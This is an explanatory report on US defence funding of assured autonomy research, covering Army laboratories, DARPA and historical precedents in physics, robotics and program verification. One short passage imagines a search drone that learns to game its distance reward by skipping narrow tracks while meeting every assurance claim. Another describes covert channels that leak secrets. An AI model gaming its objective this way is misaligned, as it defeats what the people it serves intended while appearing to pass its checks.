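# US Military Funding of Assured Autonomy Research: Army Laboratories and Universities

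## Assured autonomy and the agencies that pay for it

Assured autonomy research studies how to justify confidence that a machine acting without continuous human direction will behave safely and meet its specification. The machines are mostly drones, ground vehicles and robots, and many run on learned software. In the United States, defence agencies pay for much of the academic work, and Army laboratories write many of the research tasks that university groups carry out. This money could move researchers from one question to another (redirection) or pay for work that nobody would otherwise do (addition).

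### A drone that steers by camera

A small quadcopter can search for lost walkers by following forest tracks. Its camera takes thirty pictures a second, a neural network turns each picture into a steering command, and the flight controller tilts the aircraft to follow that command. To train the network, engineers collect footage, label each frame with the correct heading, and run a procedure that adjusts several million numbers, called weights, until the network's commands match the labels. The network is a learning-enabled component, meaning a part whose behaviour comes from training data rather than hand-written rules. The whole drone is a cyber-physical system, meaning one whose software senses and moves something in the physical world.

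The usual process for approving aircraft software does not work for the steering network. Under DO-178C, the standard that civil aviation authorities accept for airborne software, developers write requirements, trace the code back to them, and run tests until they have exercised the code's structure. For the most critical software, they must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. This works because a programmer wrote every branch for a reason that a tester can look up. The steering network's code has hardly any branches. It is a long series of multiplications and additions, and one photograph of a forest exercises nearly all of it. A tester could therefore reach full coverage in the first second of flight and still know almost nothing about how the drone behaves at dusk.

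Testing every input is also impossible. Even a colour image of 640 by 480 pixels holds 921,600 numbers, each between 0 and 255, so there are 256^921,600 possible images, a number with about 2.2 million digits. Nearly all of them are noise, but nobody has a formula for picking out the ones that show a forest.

The remaining method is to fly the drone for many hours and count the crashes. If it flies n hours without a failure in unchanging conditions, the upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n per hour, at 95 per cent confidence. A thousand hours without a failure are therefore compatible with a failure rate as high as one every 333 hours. To show that failures occur less than once in a million hours, engineers would need three million hours without a failure, or about 340 years of continuous flight for a single aircraft. The count restarts whenever they retrain the network and, strictly,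 whenever they fly the drone over a different kind of forest.

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) runs fixed-term research programmes through outside teams. *Assured Autonomy*, its public description of the programme of that name, observes that existing safety standards were developed around systems with a human in the loop, and that current methods assume a system stops learning once it enters service. The second point matters less than it may seem, because coverage tests would reveal almost nothing about the forest drone even if its weights stayed frozen. Learning in service adds to the difficulty because evidence gathered before the flight becomes outdated. DARPA's answer is "continual assurance", in which engineers provide assurance provisionally at design time, then monitor, update and re-evaluate it as the system and its surroundings change.

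Assurance here means confidence, justified by evidence, that a system will behave as required in stated conditions. It covers only those conditions, so a drone assured for flight in daylight might not be assured for flight in snow.

One source of evidence is verification, which shows by proof or exhaustive analysis that a design meets a written specification. Write the steering network as a function f that takes an image x and returns an angle. A typical specification requires that small changes to the picture cause only small changes in steering:

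for every image x′ whose pixels each differ from those of x by at most ε, |f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ δ.

An analyst can prove this without testing each image. She starts with the permitted range of each pixel, computes the range of values that the first layer of the network can produce, feeds that range into the second layer, and continues to the output. If the final range lies within δ of f(x), the property holds for every image in the set. If it does not, the network may violate the property, or the computed ranges may be too loose. Either way, the result covers only images close to one picture, and it cannot establish that the drone stays on the track because the formula does not represent the track.

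Runtime assurance avoids part of this difficulty because it doesn't require a proof about the network. A monitor watches the drone in operation and hands control to a simpler, trusted controller when safety is at risk. Suppose the trusted controller only brakes and hovers. At speed v, with reaction time τ and braking deceleration a, the drone needs a distance of vτ + v²/2a to stop. At 10 metres per second, with a reaction time of a fifth of a second and braking at 5 metres per second squared, that distance is 12 metres, so the monitor must hand over control before any obstacle is closer than that. The network may behave erratically when obstacles are farther away, but the safety argument now depends on the rangefinder, which may miss a thin branch, and on the drone being able to hover safely, which a fixed-wing aircraft or a quadcopter with a nearly flat battery could not do.

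An assurance case brings these pieces together so that someone can decide whether the drone may fly. It is a structured argument, with evidence for each claim, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Its top claim might be that the drone is safe enough to search forest tracks by day with nobody directly below. Narrower claims about steering, stopping distance, the rangefinder and the battery would support it, each backed by a proof, test record or analysis. This format makes gaps easier to find, but a well-organized argument can still rest on a poor test.

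### How the field differs from alignment research

Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. Researchers in both alignment and assured autonomy worry about learned behaviour, but those in assured autonomy tend to take the specification as given and check whether the system meets it. Alignment researchers also ask whether the goal itself is right, including any goal the system picked up in training as well as those a designer wrote down.

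Suppose the drone's designers trained it by rewarding distance covered per battery charge. It might learn to favour wide, easy tracks and skip the narrow ones where a lost walker is more likely to be. It could still steer smoothly, keep its 12 metres and come home on time, so every claim in the assurance case would hold even though the search was useless. An assurance engineer would fairly reply that the specification should have mentioned coverage of narrow tracks. Much of alignment research is about noticing such omissions, which is often manageable for a drone with a single job. It gets harder as the range of tasks widens and nobody can list in advance what the machine should take into account.

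### The funders

Six organizations appear repeatedly in this field's acknowledgements and funding calls. All are part of the Defense Department, which has used the name Department of War in its announcements since September 2025.

| Body | Place in the department | Role in research |
|---|---|---|
| DARPA | Separate agency, outside the armed services | Runs fixed-term programmes through outside teams |
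| Army Research Office (ARO) | Army | Funds basic research outside the Army, mostly at universities |
| Army Research Laboratory (ARL) | Army | Does fundamental research with its own scientists and with outside partners |
| Air Force Office of Scientific Research | Air Force | Funds basic research at universities, companies and Air Force laboratories |
| Office of Naval Research | Navy | Funds basic, applied and more advanced research for the Navy and Marine Corps |
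| Artificial Intelligence Integration Center (AI2C) | Army | Coordinates Army work on AI and invites outside research proposals |

AI2C, the least familiar of the six, is based at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. It leads the Army's AI strategy and coordinates its main development efforts, according to the U.S. Army's *Army's Pittsburgh-based center accelerates development of AI applications*. It invites research proposals through Army Futures Command's *Broad Agency Announcement for Basic, Applied, and Advanced Scientific Research* (2024), a standing funding call open until 31 May 2029.

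The call gives some idea of how prominent assurance is among the Army's research interests. It lists eight topics under autonomous platforms, including moving through cluttered terrain, surviving attack, sensing hidden targets and cooperation between air and ground vehicles, but none covers proving or monitoring safe behaviour. Assurance appears under other headings, in requests for rigorous ways to evaluate the outputs of complex AI systems and for frameworks that build testing into AI development. One item is a request for quantitative measures of the "ethical compliance" of AI systems. This is closer to the alignment question than most work in the field, though measuring compliance presupposes that someone has decided what is ethical. The list is weak evidence about spending, since the Army need not fund every item equally or at all.

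### Budget categories and award types

Most university work on assured autonomy falls into the first two numbered categories of defence research funding, basic research (6.1) and applied research (6.2). Army Futures Command defines basic research as systematic study to better understand fundamental phenomena, whether or not the ideas have known applications. It may provide a basis for later tools, "but that is not its goal". Applied research is systematic study of how to meet "a recognized and specific need". Its main feature is that it addresses general military needs and tests whether proposed solutions are feasible, but it stops short of developing a particular system.

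A general theorem about which states a machine steered by a neural network can reach would be 6.1 work. A method for checking steering networks on small Army vehicles, not tied to a particular vehicle programme, would be 6.2. Building the checker into a prototype and taking it to a field experiment would be 6.3, which the AI2C call describes as advanced research. The same professor might do the first two in one year with the same students, and the category depends a good deal on how she and her programme manager describe the work.

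The category describes the research. The legal form of the award governs the relationship between the agency and the university, and federal law distinguishes three main forms by their purpose:

- A procurement contract buys property or services for the government's direct benefit or use.
- A grant transfers something of value to the recipient to serve a public purpose that a law authorises. The agency does not expect to be substantially involved in the work.
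- A cooperative agreement has the same purpose as a grant, except that the agency does expect substantial involvement.

The AI2C call bars fees and profit in grants and cooperative agreements. It also allows more flexible instruments, such as technology investment agreements, which are meant to split costs evenly between the government and the recipient where practicable.

"Substantial involvement" can mean that government scientists do part of the research. The Army Research Office's *Staff Research Program* (2025) offers cooperative agreements whose principal purpose is to let ARO's own scientists take part in collaborative research at outside institutions. The Army's collaborative research alliances, which join its scientists with universities and companies, usually use cooperative agreements too. Government scientists who share in the work have more chances to influence it after the award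 than they would under a grant. But an agency exerts much of its influence before the award, by choosing the topics and selecting proposals, and it can do that as easily with a grant as with a contract.

### The Army Research Laboratory and the commands above it

The Army Research Laboratory describes itself as the Army's "sole fundamental research laboratory" and organises its science into eleven competencies. None is named for autonomy, so work on assured autonomy has to fit within competencies such as mechanical sciences, military information sciences, humans in complex systems, and network, cyber and computational sciences.

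The Army Research Laboratory's *Who We Are* lists three directorates. The copy cited here is hosted outside the Army's domain and predates the change of director in June 2026. The Army Research Directorate does in-house research and manages the laboratory's flagship programmes. ARO, founded in 1951 and based in North Carolina's Research Triangle Park, funds basic research outside the laboratory. The Research Business Directorate handles budgets, partnerships and laboratory operations. Another version, on the laboratory's own site, confirms that ARO is part of the laboratory and gives its staff as more than 100. The announcement of the new acting director, Kimberly Ploskonka, also mentions the business directorate, which she used to run (Army Research Laboratory, 2026).

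ARO's place within DEVCOM, the Combat Capabilities Development Command, is slightly ambiguous. DEVCOM's *Army-sponsored students advance materials science research, file patent* (2026) describes ARO as the Army's principal office for university research and as part of DEVCOM, without mentioning ARL, but ARO's web page is still on ARL's site. This matters little to university applicants, since ARO and ARL both belong to DEVCOM.

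ARL has its headquarters in Adelphi, Maryland, and regional sites in Los Angeles (Playa Vista), Austin, Chicago, Boston and Aberdeen Proving Ground, Maryland. The first four place Army staff near large research universities. The laboratory says the sites are meant to build lasting partnerships and draw on regional expertise. Proximity makes joint work easier to arrange, whether or not it affects which problems researchers study.

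The Army has rearranged the commands above DEVCOM three times in about a year. On 2 October 2025 it closed Army Futures Command after seven years and merged it with the Training and Doctrine Command to form the Transformation and Training Command (T2COM), as Breaking Defense's *Army sunsets Futures Command, activates Transformation, Training Command* (2025) reported. Executive Gov, a trade outlet, reported that T2COM would develop priorities for science and technology under the management of the Army's acquisition secretary.

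On 12 February 2026, the Army activated Futures and Concepts Command, with more than 25,000 people, under T2COM (Borgeson, 2026, *U.S. Army Futures and Concepts Command activated under T2COM*). The new command listed DEVCOM among its subordinate commands, so by July 2026 the chain of command ran from ARL up through DEVCOM and Futures and Concepts Command to T2COM.

The Army changed that line again about eight months after it activated Futures and Concepts Command. On 1 October 2026, a day after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new four-star command for autonomous warfare, acting Army secretary Adam Telle ordered the creation of a Futures and Autonomous Systems Command (FASCOM). The order did not specify FASCOM's leader, location or starting date, according to *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare* (Scanlon, 2026). *Three-star will head Army's new autonomy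 command* (Lawrence, 2026) reported that the Army then renamed Futures and Concepts Command as FASCOM and kept DEVCOM under it. *Army converts Futures and Concepts Command to Futures and Autonomy Command* (Myers, 2026) reported that FASCOM is also the Army's component of Hegseth's new command. These announcements did not make clear whether T2COM remains above FASCOM.

The laboratory that writes research tasks for universities answers, through DEVCOM, to a command whose first job is to develop autonomous formations. Scanlon reported that Telle's order also gives priority to fielding several kinds of autonomous system by fiscal 2028, including combat vehicles and machines that clear minefields. The deadline could raise demand for assurance, because commanders will want to know whether the machines work, but it could also draw money towards whatever is quickest to field. The renaming is less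 than two months old, too recent for new university awards to show which effect it will have.

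## Historical studies of military funding in computing and robotics

Historians have had far longer to study earlier defence programmes. They have read agency files, interviewed the people who awarded the money and added up old budgets, but they still disagree about what effect the funding had. The debate began over physics, which received large-scale military funding before computing did.

### Physics and the services after 1945

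By the late 1940s the federal government was spending about a billion dollars a year on research and development, mainly through the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission. The Korean War raised that spending permanently, according to Kevles in *Cold war and hot physics*. During the war, in 1951, the Army established ARO at Duke University as the Office of Ordnance Research. The military supplied 96 per cent of academic physicists' research funds in 1949 and 98 per cent in 1954, according to Kaiser (2020) in *Physics in the 20th Century*.

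Those figures come from the historian Paul Forman, whose 1987 article "Behind Quantum Electronics" started the dispute. Forman used funding statistics, laboratory records and physicists' own statements to argue that the money changed the character of American physics as well as its size. Physicists turned towards techniques the services wanted, such as ways to generate and control microwaves. They still believed that they chose their own problems, which Forman thought made the change harder to see.

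The maser, the microwave forerunner of the laser, shows how ambiguous the evidence can be. Charles Townes of Columbia University developed the idea while serving on a committee that advised the Office of Naval Research on millimetre waves, and his oral history, AIP's *Charles Townes*, treats the maser as an outcome of that work. The Navy had its own reasons for wanting shorter wavelengths, as did Townes, who used microwaves to study molecules. A historian could argue that the Navy's needs drew Townes into the work or that he used naval money for his own project, and the committee's papers would fit either account.

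Kevles replied that physicists kept real control. They sat on the committees that advised the government and, from 1951, had access to the White House. Physics flourished and diversified under military patronage, with particle physics growing alongside the electronics that the services could use. He also objected to the idea that military money had distorted physics, since there is no undistorted physics to compare it with. An essay in Berfrois describes historians of science still arguing sharply over Forman's claim nearly a quarter of a century after the Soviet collapse.

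The growth of particle physics is good evidence against the view that military money crowded out everything without a military use. It is weaker evidence against Forman's narrower claim about fields close to the services' needs, where both the money and the techniques were concentrated. The missing baseline is also a problem for Kevles, because without knowing how physics would have developed otherwise, nobody can say that its direction was unaffected.

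### The Mansfield Amendment

If military funding for one kind of research ended suddenly, historians could study its influence by looking at what the researchers did next. Congress came close to creating this situation in November 1969, when Section 203 of the defence authorization act for 1970 barred the Defense Department from funding research without a "direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation". The section is known as the Mansfield Amendment, after Senator Mike Mansfield.

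GAO, Congress's auditor, examined the results for Mansfield in *Implementation of 1970 Defense Procurement Authorization Act*, using agency records and interviews with officials. The agencies had reviewed about 6,600 basic research projects.

| Agency | Projects reviewed | Projects disqualified |
|---|---|---|
| Army | 1,579 | 64 (4.1 per cent) |
| Navy | 2,493 | 219 (8.8 per cent) |
| Air Force | 1,896 | 151 (8.0 per cent) |
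| DARPA (then called ARPA) | 403 | 0 |
| Defense Atomic Support Agency | 258 | 0 |

All 64 of the Army's disqualified projects came from ARO's Durham office. Its chief scientist had rejected 78 of 487 projects, but Army headquarters thought he had been too strict and reinstated 14. One disqualified project was a study of Riemann surfaces, a topic in pure mathematics, which the office and its predecessor had supported for 16 years at a cost of about $289,000. Five Army laboratories had endorsed the study, though they said it had no direct application to their needs.

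The immediate financial effect was small. The disqualified projects accounted for $8.8 million of that year's research budget, about 2 per cent, and the services cancelled only $2.2 million of it. GAO warned that this understated the loss, because the services paid for most projects a year at a time and would probably have renewed many of them.

The review probably changed how research was described more than the research itself. The Durham office asked its scientific divisions to rewrite their statements of relevance in lay terms, and it accepted any research expected to improve equipment for functions as broad as mobility or surveillance. Officials told GAO that the right phrases could make nearly any project look relevant. This makes official descriptions less reliable as evidence of what researchers did, which is also a problem for studies of funding calls, such as the later one by Widder,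 Gururaja and Suchman on AI.

The best-known account of military funding for university AI is the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), which relies on published work and interviews and makes little use of archives. It reports that the amendment quickly reduced some military support for basic research and pushed much of the rest towards applications. DARPA's funding for the main AI centres at Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford hardly fell, but the demand for interim reports and tangible results grew.

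*Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman 2002) describes the amendment as a ban on basic research in the Defense Department. That is too strong, since GAO's table shows that more than nine in ten basic projects survived. The book's evidence about paperwork is more convincing. Lawrence Roberts, who ran DARPA's computing office at the time, recalled that the office's submissions to Congress on AI stressed possible impact over theory. Congress repealed the amendment a year later, but the department kept the policies it had adopted to comply.

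Roland and Shiman estimate that the computing office's budget was roughly 60 per cent basic and 40 per cent applied research at the start of the 1970s, and about the reverse in the second half of the decade. The amendment was only partly responsible for this change. DARPA's director told Congress that the agency had begun its own review of military relevance in late 1967, two years before the vote. In 1973 the British mathematician James Lighthill published a sceptical survey of AI, which led the Defense Department to commission its own assessment. George Heilmeier, who became DARPA's director in 1975, complained that AI researchers wanted "a cashier's booth set up in the Pentagon". He asked what each proposal's milestones were and what would count as success, and he cut speech research when it missed its targets.

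Most of the shift toward applied research happened under DARPA director George Heilmeier, about six years after Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment. The amendment made it easier to demand applications, but a director with firm views and the power to refuse approval seems to have mattered more than the law.

### Strategic Computing and the Autonomous Land Vehicle

In 1983 DARPA launched Strategic Computing, a ten-year programme that spent an extra $1 billion in pursuit of machine intelligence. DARPA commissioned Roland and Shiman to write the programme's history. The official who hired them wanted a book based mainly on interviews with himself and his colleagues, but Roland and Shiman insisted on using documents. They argued for months over who would control the findings, and lost their funding before they finished. They never obtained full access to DARPA's records and found better papers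 in former employees' attics and garages. These difficulties make the book more credible as an independent account, but gaps in the record remain.

Robert Kahn, then head of DARPA's computing office, conceived the programme to restore basic research after the Heilmeier years. He drew the plan as a pyramid, with chip-making at the bottom, computer architecture above it and machine intelligence at the top. Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, thought Congress would want to know what the research was for. Kahn considered it rather foolish to promise specific applications of uncertain research, according to the Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate and Battle Management*, but Cooper promised them and secured the funding. The promised applications were an electronic assistant for Air Force pilots, a battle management system for the Navy and a self-driving vehicle for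 the Army.

The military need therefore came second, at least in part, because Kahn already had a research agenda and Cooper attached uses to it that the services and Congress would recognise. This is closer to Kevles's picture of scientists steering their patrons than to Forman's. It is harder to say which account the budget supports. According to the National Research Council, federal spending on basic AI research rose from $44.1 million in 1984 to $86 million in 1988, while spending on applied AI research rose from $61.5 million to $188 million. Basic research funding nearly doubled, but its share of the total fell. The council calls such budget labels somewhat arbitrary, but the growth is too large for relabelling to explain all of it. On these figures, defence money mostly expanded research in the 1980s, and applied research grew faster than basic.

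Cooper's promise of a vehicle began to affect the work. The Autonomous Land Vehicle was an eight-wheeled robot twelve feet tall, which the contractor Martin Marietta built and tested near Denver. According to Lockheed Martin, the company's successor, the vehicle followed a road for just over half a mile in its first public trial, before about 80 military and academic guests. The National Academies' *Technology Development for Army Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (2002) credited it with the next major advance in outdoor mobility. The run was very weak evidence of reliability, because by the 3/n rule, half a mile without a failure is compatible with six failures a mile.

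Public trials rewarded Martin Marietta for getting a vehicle down the road, whether or not it used the newest research. FreakTakes' *An Interview with Chuck Thorpe* reports that Ronald Ohlander, the DARPA manager who funded the vision research, concluded that the company did not care enough about testing new algorithms. He gave Carnegie Mellon money to combine the programme's vision work, since its researchers were already testing software on their own slow vehicle, the Terregator. The university group thus gained a larger part in choosing and testing methods, which nobody had planned.

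In an Army paper from the 1980s, Leighty and Lane describe a partnership in which DARPA developed the navigation technology and the Army's tank command turned it into demonstrations for soldiers. Strategic Computing never produced the promised machine intelligence, and by the early 1990s its managers had moved on to high-performance computing.

The Army formed the Army Research Laboratory (ARL) in 1992 by merging several existing laboratories, and ARL began joint programmes with companies and universities during that decade. According to ARL's *Collaborative Technology and Research Alliances*, universities bring new ideas to these programmes, companies carry results towards use, and ARL's researchers keep the work "oriented toward solving complex Army technology problems". Later alliances on small autonomous systems (2008) and robotics (2010) followed this pattern. Army engineers in an alliance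 work with professors during the research, whereas under Strategic Computing they had mostly received technology that DARPA's teams developed.

### Program verification and the security agencies

The closest precedent for assured autonomy is program verification, which applies proof to ordinary hand-written software. In both fields, defence agencies paid academics for assurance about machines that the agencies meant to use. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie recounts the history of program verification in *Mechanizing Proof* (2001). Clayton's review, *Tale of leaky data, bugs and spooks*, describes the book as an account of how verification "came to promise so much and deliver so little".

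*Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (MacKenzie and Pottinger, 1997) gives the fullest account of the military side of this history, drawing on technical reports and interviews with participants. MacKenzie and Pottinger caution that much of the record is still classified. The Naval Research Laboratory and ARO gave their study some support, though it is hardly flattering to the agencies involved.

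The need for secure computers arose in the 1960s, when several people could first use one computer at once. Universities could tolerate students reading each other's files, but the Air Force could not let a user with a low clearance share a machine with secret data. A panel it commissioned estimated in 1972 that working around this restriction cost $100 million a year. Teams hired to break into existing systems always succeeded. Roger Schell, the Air Force major behind the panel, concluded that testing would never be enough, because a system that survived one attack might still be vulnerable to another that the testers had not thought of.

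Schell's alternative was to put every security decision into a small program called a kernel and prove that the kernel obeyed a mathematical model of security. Air Force money paid for the model that prevailed, which David Bell and Leonard LaPadula developed at the Mitre Corporation. Write L(s) for the clearance of a running program s and L(o) for the classification of a file o. The model has two main rules:

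- s may read o only if L(s) ≥ L(o).
- If s can read o₁ while it can write to o₂, then L(o₂) ≥ L(o₁).

The first rule is the usual rule for paper documents. The second guards against a program that does its job properly while also copying secrets into an unclassified file. Bell and LaPadula then proved that if a system starts in a secure state, and every permitted step keeps it secure, it stays secure. An evaluator therefore only has to check that each kind of step obeys the rules, rather than imagine every attack.

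This model reflects the concerns of its military funder. It is designed to keep information secret, and its levels are those of military clearances. Banks cared more about unauthorised changes to data than unauthorised reading, and had no such hierarchy of clearances. Researchers could have started from the banks' problem, and the Mitre group did some work on it, but confidentiality remained the main concern.

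The model also left gaps. A program that sends documents to printers has to handle several levels at once, so designers had to exempt it from the second rule and show separately that it could be trusted. A program with access to secrets could also signal to a program without access by opening and closing a shared file. The other program would find the file locked or free and could read the pattern as ones and zeros. In 1985 John McLean of the Naval Research Laboratory described a system that answers any request by reducing every classification to the lowest level. He claimed that Bell and LaPadula's theorem holds for this system, although everybody can then read everything. Whether this refutes the model is disputed, but it is the same kind of problem as the search drone that meets its specification and skips the narrow tracks.

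Proving properties of real software was very slow. SRI, a research institute in California, began designing a provably secure operating system in 1973. Its specification filled 400 pages, and by 1980 the team was joking that the initials might stand for "potentially secure". A group at the University of California, Los Angeles, verified 35 to 40 per cent of a kernel and never finished. With Gypsy, a verification system from the University of Texas, trained specialists each verified perhaps two to six lines of code a day, and there were fewer than 200 such specialists. At that rate, verifying the nearly 50,000 statements of a kernel that Digital Equipment Corporation later built would have taken between 33 and 100 person-years.

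In 1985 the Defense Department issued the final version of its standard for secure computers, known as the Orange Book. The highest grade, A1, required a proof that the design satisfied the security model, but no proof that the program matched the design. Officials had expected to add a higher grade requiring this second proof, but never did. Robert Boyer and J Moore, who had built one of the leading theorem provers, called the arrangement a "travesty of mathematical proof". Peter Neumann of SRI defended it, arguing that proofs about code are worthless if the design is wrong, and that a vendor will have changed the code by the time anyone finishes proving it.

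Both had a point, and in the early projects one team did write the code while another wrote the proofs, as Boyer and Moore had feared. At the System Development Corporation, which worked on a secure military network, the programmers finished first and the mathematicians then derived the specification from the code. On a later project, the company had its proof team check the programmers' work line by line. This worked much better, though the evaluation alone took five years.

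The agencies influenced the verification tools as well as the theorems proved with them. Designers who wanted an A1 rating had to use a verification system endorsed by the evaluation centre at the National Security Agency (NSA). The centre endorsed three systems, which their developers had to convert to run on its ageing type of computer just as everyone else was moving to separate machines. Endorsement also brought export controls. Stephen Walker, the Pentagon official who had done most to create the centre, complained that the NSA was killing technologies it should have promoted.

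Walker's complaint points to a kind of influence that is largely absent from the physics dispute. The NSA paid for work these researchers wanted to do, rather than drawing them away from better problems, and then made the results difficult to use. Commercial demand might have compensated for this, but there was little. Honeywell sold fewer than 30 copies of the first A1 system. Digital cancelled its kernel after a successful field test, partly because export rules would have interfered with sales even to close allies.

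NSA secrecy has also left a gap in the evidence. Computer security researchers with NSA grants could not name the agency as their funder, so any count based on their published acknowledgements will miss some military funding.

DARPA returned to software proofs decades later in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme. Quanta Magazine (2016) reports that a team of hackers had six weeks to disrupt an unmanned Little Bird helicopter running the new software, and failed. The proofs covered key parts of the computer system, so they gave good protection against intruders, but they did not show that the aircraft would fly sensibly without human control.

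### The missing comparison

Archives document motives and decisions well, such as why Schell wanted proofs, how Cooper won support for a robot vehicle, and which mathematics the Army dropped. They cannot show what research the same people would have done with other funding, even if more files are released. Historians can only look for evidence in cases where military funding stopped or the money came from someone else.

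The Mansfield Amendment offers one test of whether military money was replaceable. GAO noted that the National Science Foundation had asked for a larger budget, partly to continue good projects that the Defense Department no longer funded, and the National Research Council reports that several computer science programmes did move to the foundation. GAO reported within months of the review, too early to know whether most of the work carried on unchanged.

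Verification offers some better clues about whether research depended on the security agencies. One of the field's pioneers recalled in an NSA journal that in the 1960s he had considered program proof a topic for pure academic research, so the basic idea did not depend on those agencies. SRI's *Formal software methods* states that the NSA sponsored the institute's first major verification method in the 1970s, but that SRI itself paid for its successor, PVS, which became one of the most widely used tools of its kind. That suggests the work could survive without the NSA, but SRI had acquired its expertise through government grants, and a group without it might never have built PVS.

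Europe comes closest to a real comparison. European governments also wrote standards for secure computers, but theirs assessed how many security functions a product had separately from how sure anyone could be that they worked. This allowed for proofs about simple systems, which the Orange Book had discouraged by tying the strongest assurance to elaborate military features. MacKenzie and Pottinger observed in 1997 that leadership in verification was passing from security to safety-critical systems such as aircraft controls, where Europeans were much more prominent. With civilian funding, American researchers might have turned to safety-critical systems earlier, but they might also have had no funding at all, since American banks and computer companies in the 1980s showed little interest in paying for proofs.

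## What budgets and award records show

Budget requests, appropriations tables and award notices for current research are public, but they are easy to misread. A figure in a headline may be the amount the president requested, the amount in one chamber's bill, the amount Congress finally provided, or the most an agency could pay over several years.

### The request for fiscal 2027

For fiscal year 2027, which began on 1 October 2026, the president asked Congress for $2.144 billion for the Defense Department's basic research (6.1) and $6.087 billion for its applied research (6.2), according to the University of Washington's *More Information on the Administration Budget Request*. Those sums are $207 million and $1.072 billion below the 2026 levels, and the Army would bear more than half of each net reduction. Its basic research would fall by $129 million, about a quarter, to $396.1 million,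 and its applied research would fall by $608.9 million, about two-fifths, to $914 million.

Summaries of the request differ slightly. Harvard University's *President Trump Releases FY27 Budget Request* put basic research at $2.232 billion, but it was written before the Pentagon had released detailed documents. A table from the Association of Public and Land-grant Universities, included in Southern Illinois University's *FY27 Appropriations* (2026), gives the same request as Washington but a slightly higher level for 2026, $2.374 billion. The proposed cut to basic research is 9 or 10 per cent, depending on the 2026 baseline.

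The same request would raise total defence spending by 42 per cent, to $1.5 trillion. Science and technology funding (categories 6.1 to 6.3) would also grow, from $21.8 billion to $25.2 billion. Subtracting basic and applied research leaves about $16.9 billion for 6.3 work such as prototypes, up from roughly $12.2 billion in 2026. DARPA's budget would rise by 15 per cent to $5.0 billion. A university group that can attach its safety monitor to a prototype might therefore find more money, while a group proving general theorems for the Army would find less. The request came months before the Army's October order to field autonomous vehicles by 2028, but it favours the same kind of work.

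Congress need not follow the request. *How Congress is reshaping the administration's FY27 budget* (McDougall, 2026) reports that three of the four House and Senate committees that handle the defence budget had marked up their own versions by 11 August 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends $1,072.7 billion, with extra money for areas including munitions, drones, missile defence and shipbuilding. Basic research is not on that list, which is not exhaustive. The total is about four thousand times the size of the Army's largest line for basic research, so it does not indicate how much university researchers would receive.

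Harvard's office expected Congress to pass at least one continuing resolution, a stopgap spending law, and to return to the 2027 budget in December, after the midterm elections. A continuing resolution generally holds spending near the previous year's rate. That would give Army basic research more money than the request, but agencies usually cannot start new programmes under one. According to the Senate committee, fiscal 2025 was the first full year the armed forces spent under a continuing resolution.

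### One Army line from request to law

Congress's response to the 2026 request better shows how it treats proposed cuts. Defense Research Sciences, the largest line in the Army's basic research budget, accounts for about half of it. The university association's table covers this line and two others that fund work at universities. Amounts are in millions of dollars, not adjusted for inflation.

| Army budget line | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 request | 2026 House | 2026 Senate | 2026 final |
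|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Research Sciences | 334.7 | 297.7 | 237.7 | 339.0 | 242.2 | 258.2 |
| University Research Initiatives | 85.7 | 78.2 | 78.9 | 79.9 | 78.9 | 78.9 |
| University and Industry Research Centers | 124.9 | 113.5 | 69.4 | 118.3 | 72.4 | 72.4 |

The House wanted to restore Defense Research Sciences to slightly more than its 2024 level, while the Senate added only $4.5 million to the request. The final agreement, at $258.2 million, was $20.5 million above the request but 23 per cent below 2024. The other two lines ended at the Senate's figure, and the one for research centres fell 42 per cent in two years. A laboratory that had planned around the House bill would have received much less than it expected, though a single budget is weak evidence of a pattern.

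Funding drops this steep might eventually give historians some of the comparison they lacked between research with and without Army money. If that money mostly added research, some of the work should now stop, whereas if it mostly redirected researchers, some of them should return to other questions. The effect would be easier to isolate if other funders held steady, but the main civilian funder may not.

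The president's request would cut the National Science Foundation (NSF) by 55 per cent, from $8.75 billion to $3.96 billion. The administration estimates that the foundation's awards would drop from 7,400 in 2025 to 2,900 in 2027, and that applicants' success rate would fall from 19 to 8 per cent. In 2026 the defence basic research budget was about 27 per cent the size of the NSF's. Under the request it would be 54 per cent, even though defence basic research funding would also fall. Universities could become more dependent on defence money while receiving less of it. The House has proposed $7 billion for the foundation, which would make the change much smaller.

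Universities' dependence on federal funding gives the department leverage over more than research topics. Peck (2026) reported in *Academic institutions sever foreign research ties to comply with Pentagon order* that the department ordered 30 universities in October 2026 to review their foreign ties or risk losing that funding.

### Competing for a university award

The Multidisciplinary University Research Initiative (MURI) funds teams that span several fields and usually several universities. The Army, Navy and Air Force research offices publish a list of topics each year, and teams apply under one of them. For the 2026 awards, the Office of Naval Research's *Department of Defense Multidisciplinary Research Program of the University Research Initiative (MURI)* (2025) set a deadline of 2 May 2025 for white papers (short proposal outlines) and 5 September for full applications. The Department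 of Defense announced the winners on 29 October 2026, almost eighteen months after the first deadline.

Reviewers read 451 white papers and 74 full proposals and chose 20 teams, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Awards $150 Million to 20 University Research Teams* (2026). About one white paper in 23 led to an award, as did 27 per cent of full proposals. The first rate exaggerates how selective the programme is compared with the NSF, because a white paper takes much less work than a full proposal.

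The awards total $150 million, an average of $7.5 million per team over five years. The 20 teams include 57 institutions, so a typical member university would receive perhaps half a million dollars a year, enough for a few students and part of a professor's time. Later payments depend on satisfactory progress and funding from Congress. The three services' University Research Initiatives budget lines, which fund the programme, fell from a combined $377 million in 2024 to $249 million in 2026. If every year's group of winners cost the same as this one, five overlapping groups would use $150 million of that funding each year.

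The success rate is weak evidence about the direction of research, because all 451 teams had to fit their ideas to topics the agencies had already chosen. A team with a good idea outside the list had no reason to enter. Some applicants may have changed their plans to fit, and others may have changed only their wording, as Army officials did after the Mansfield Amendment. The $150 million is also not specific to autonomy, and the department's examples of past successes come from fuel cells, X-ray imaging and materials.

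Some large awards attract far less competition. The Army received only one bid each for a 2020 contract with Carnegie Mellon University, worth up to $70 million, and a 2025 contract with the University of Maryland, although the Maryland contract was formally open to everyone. The two universities also hold the best-known Army agreements on autonomy.

### Reading the Maryland agreement

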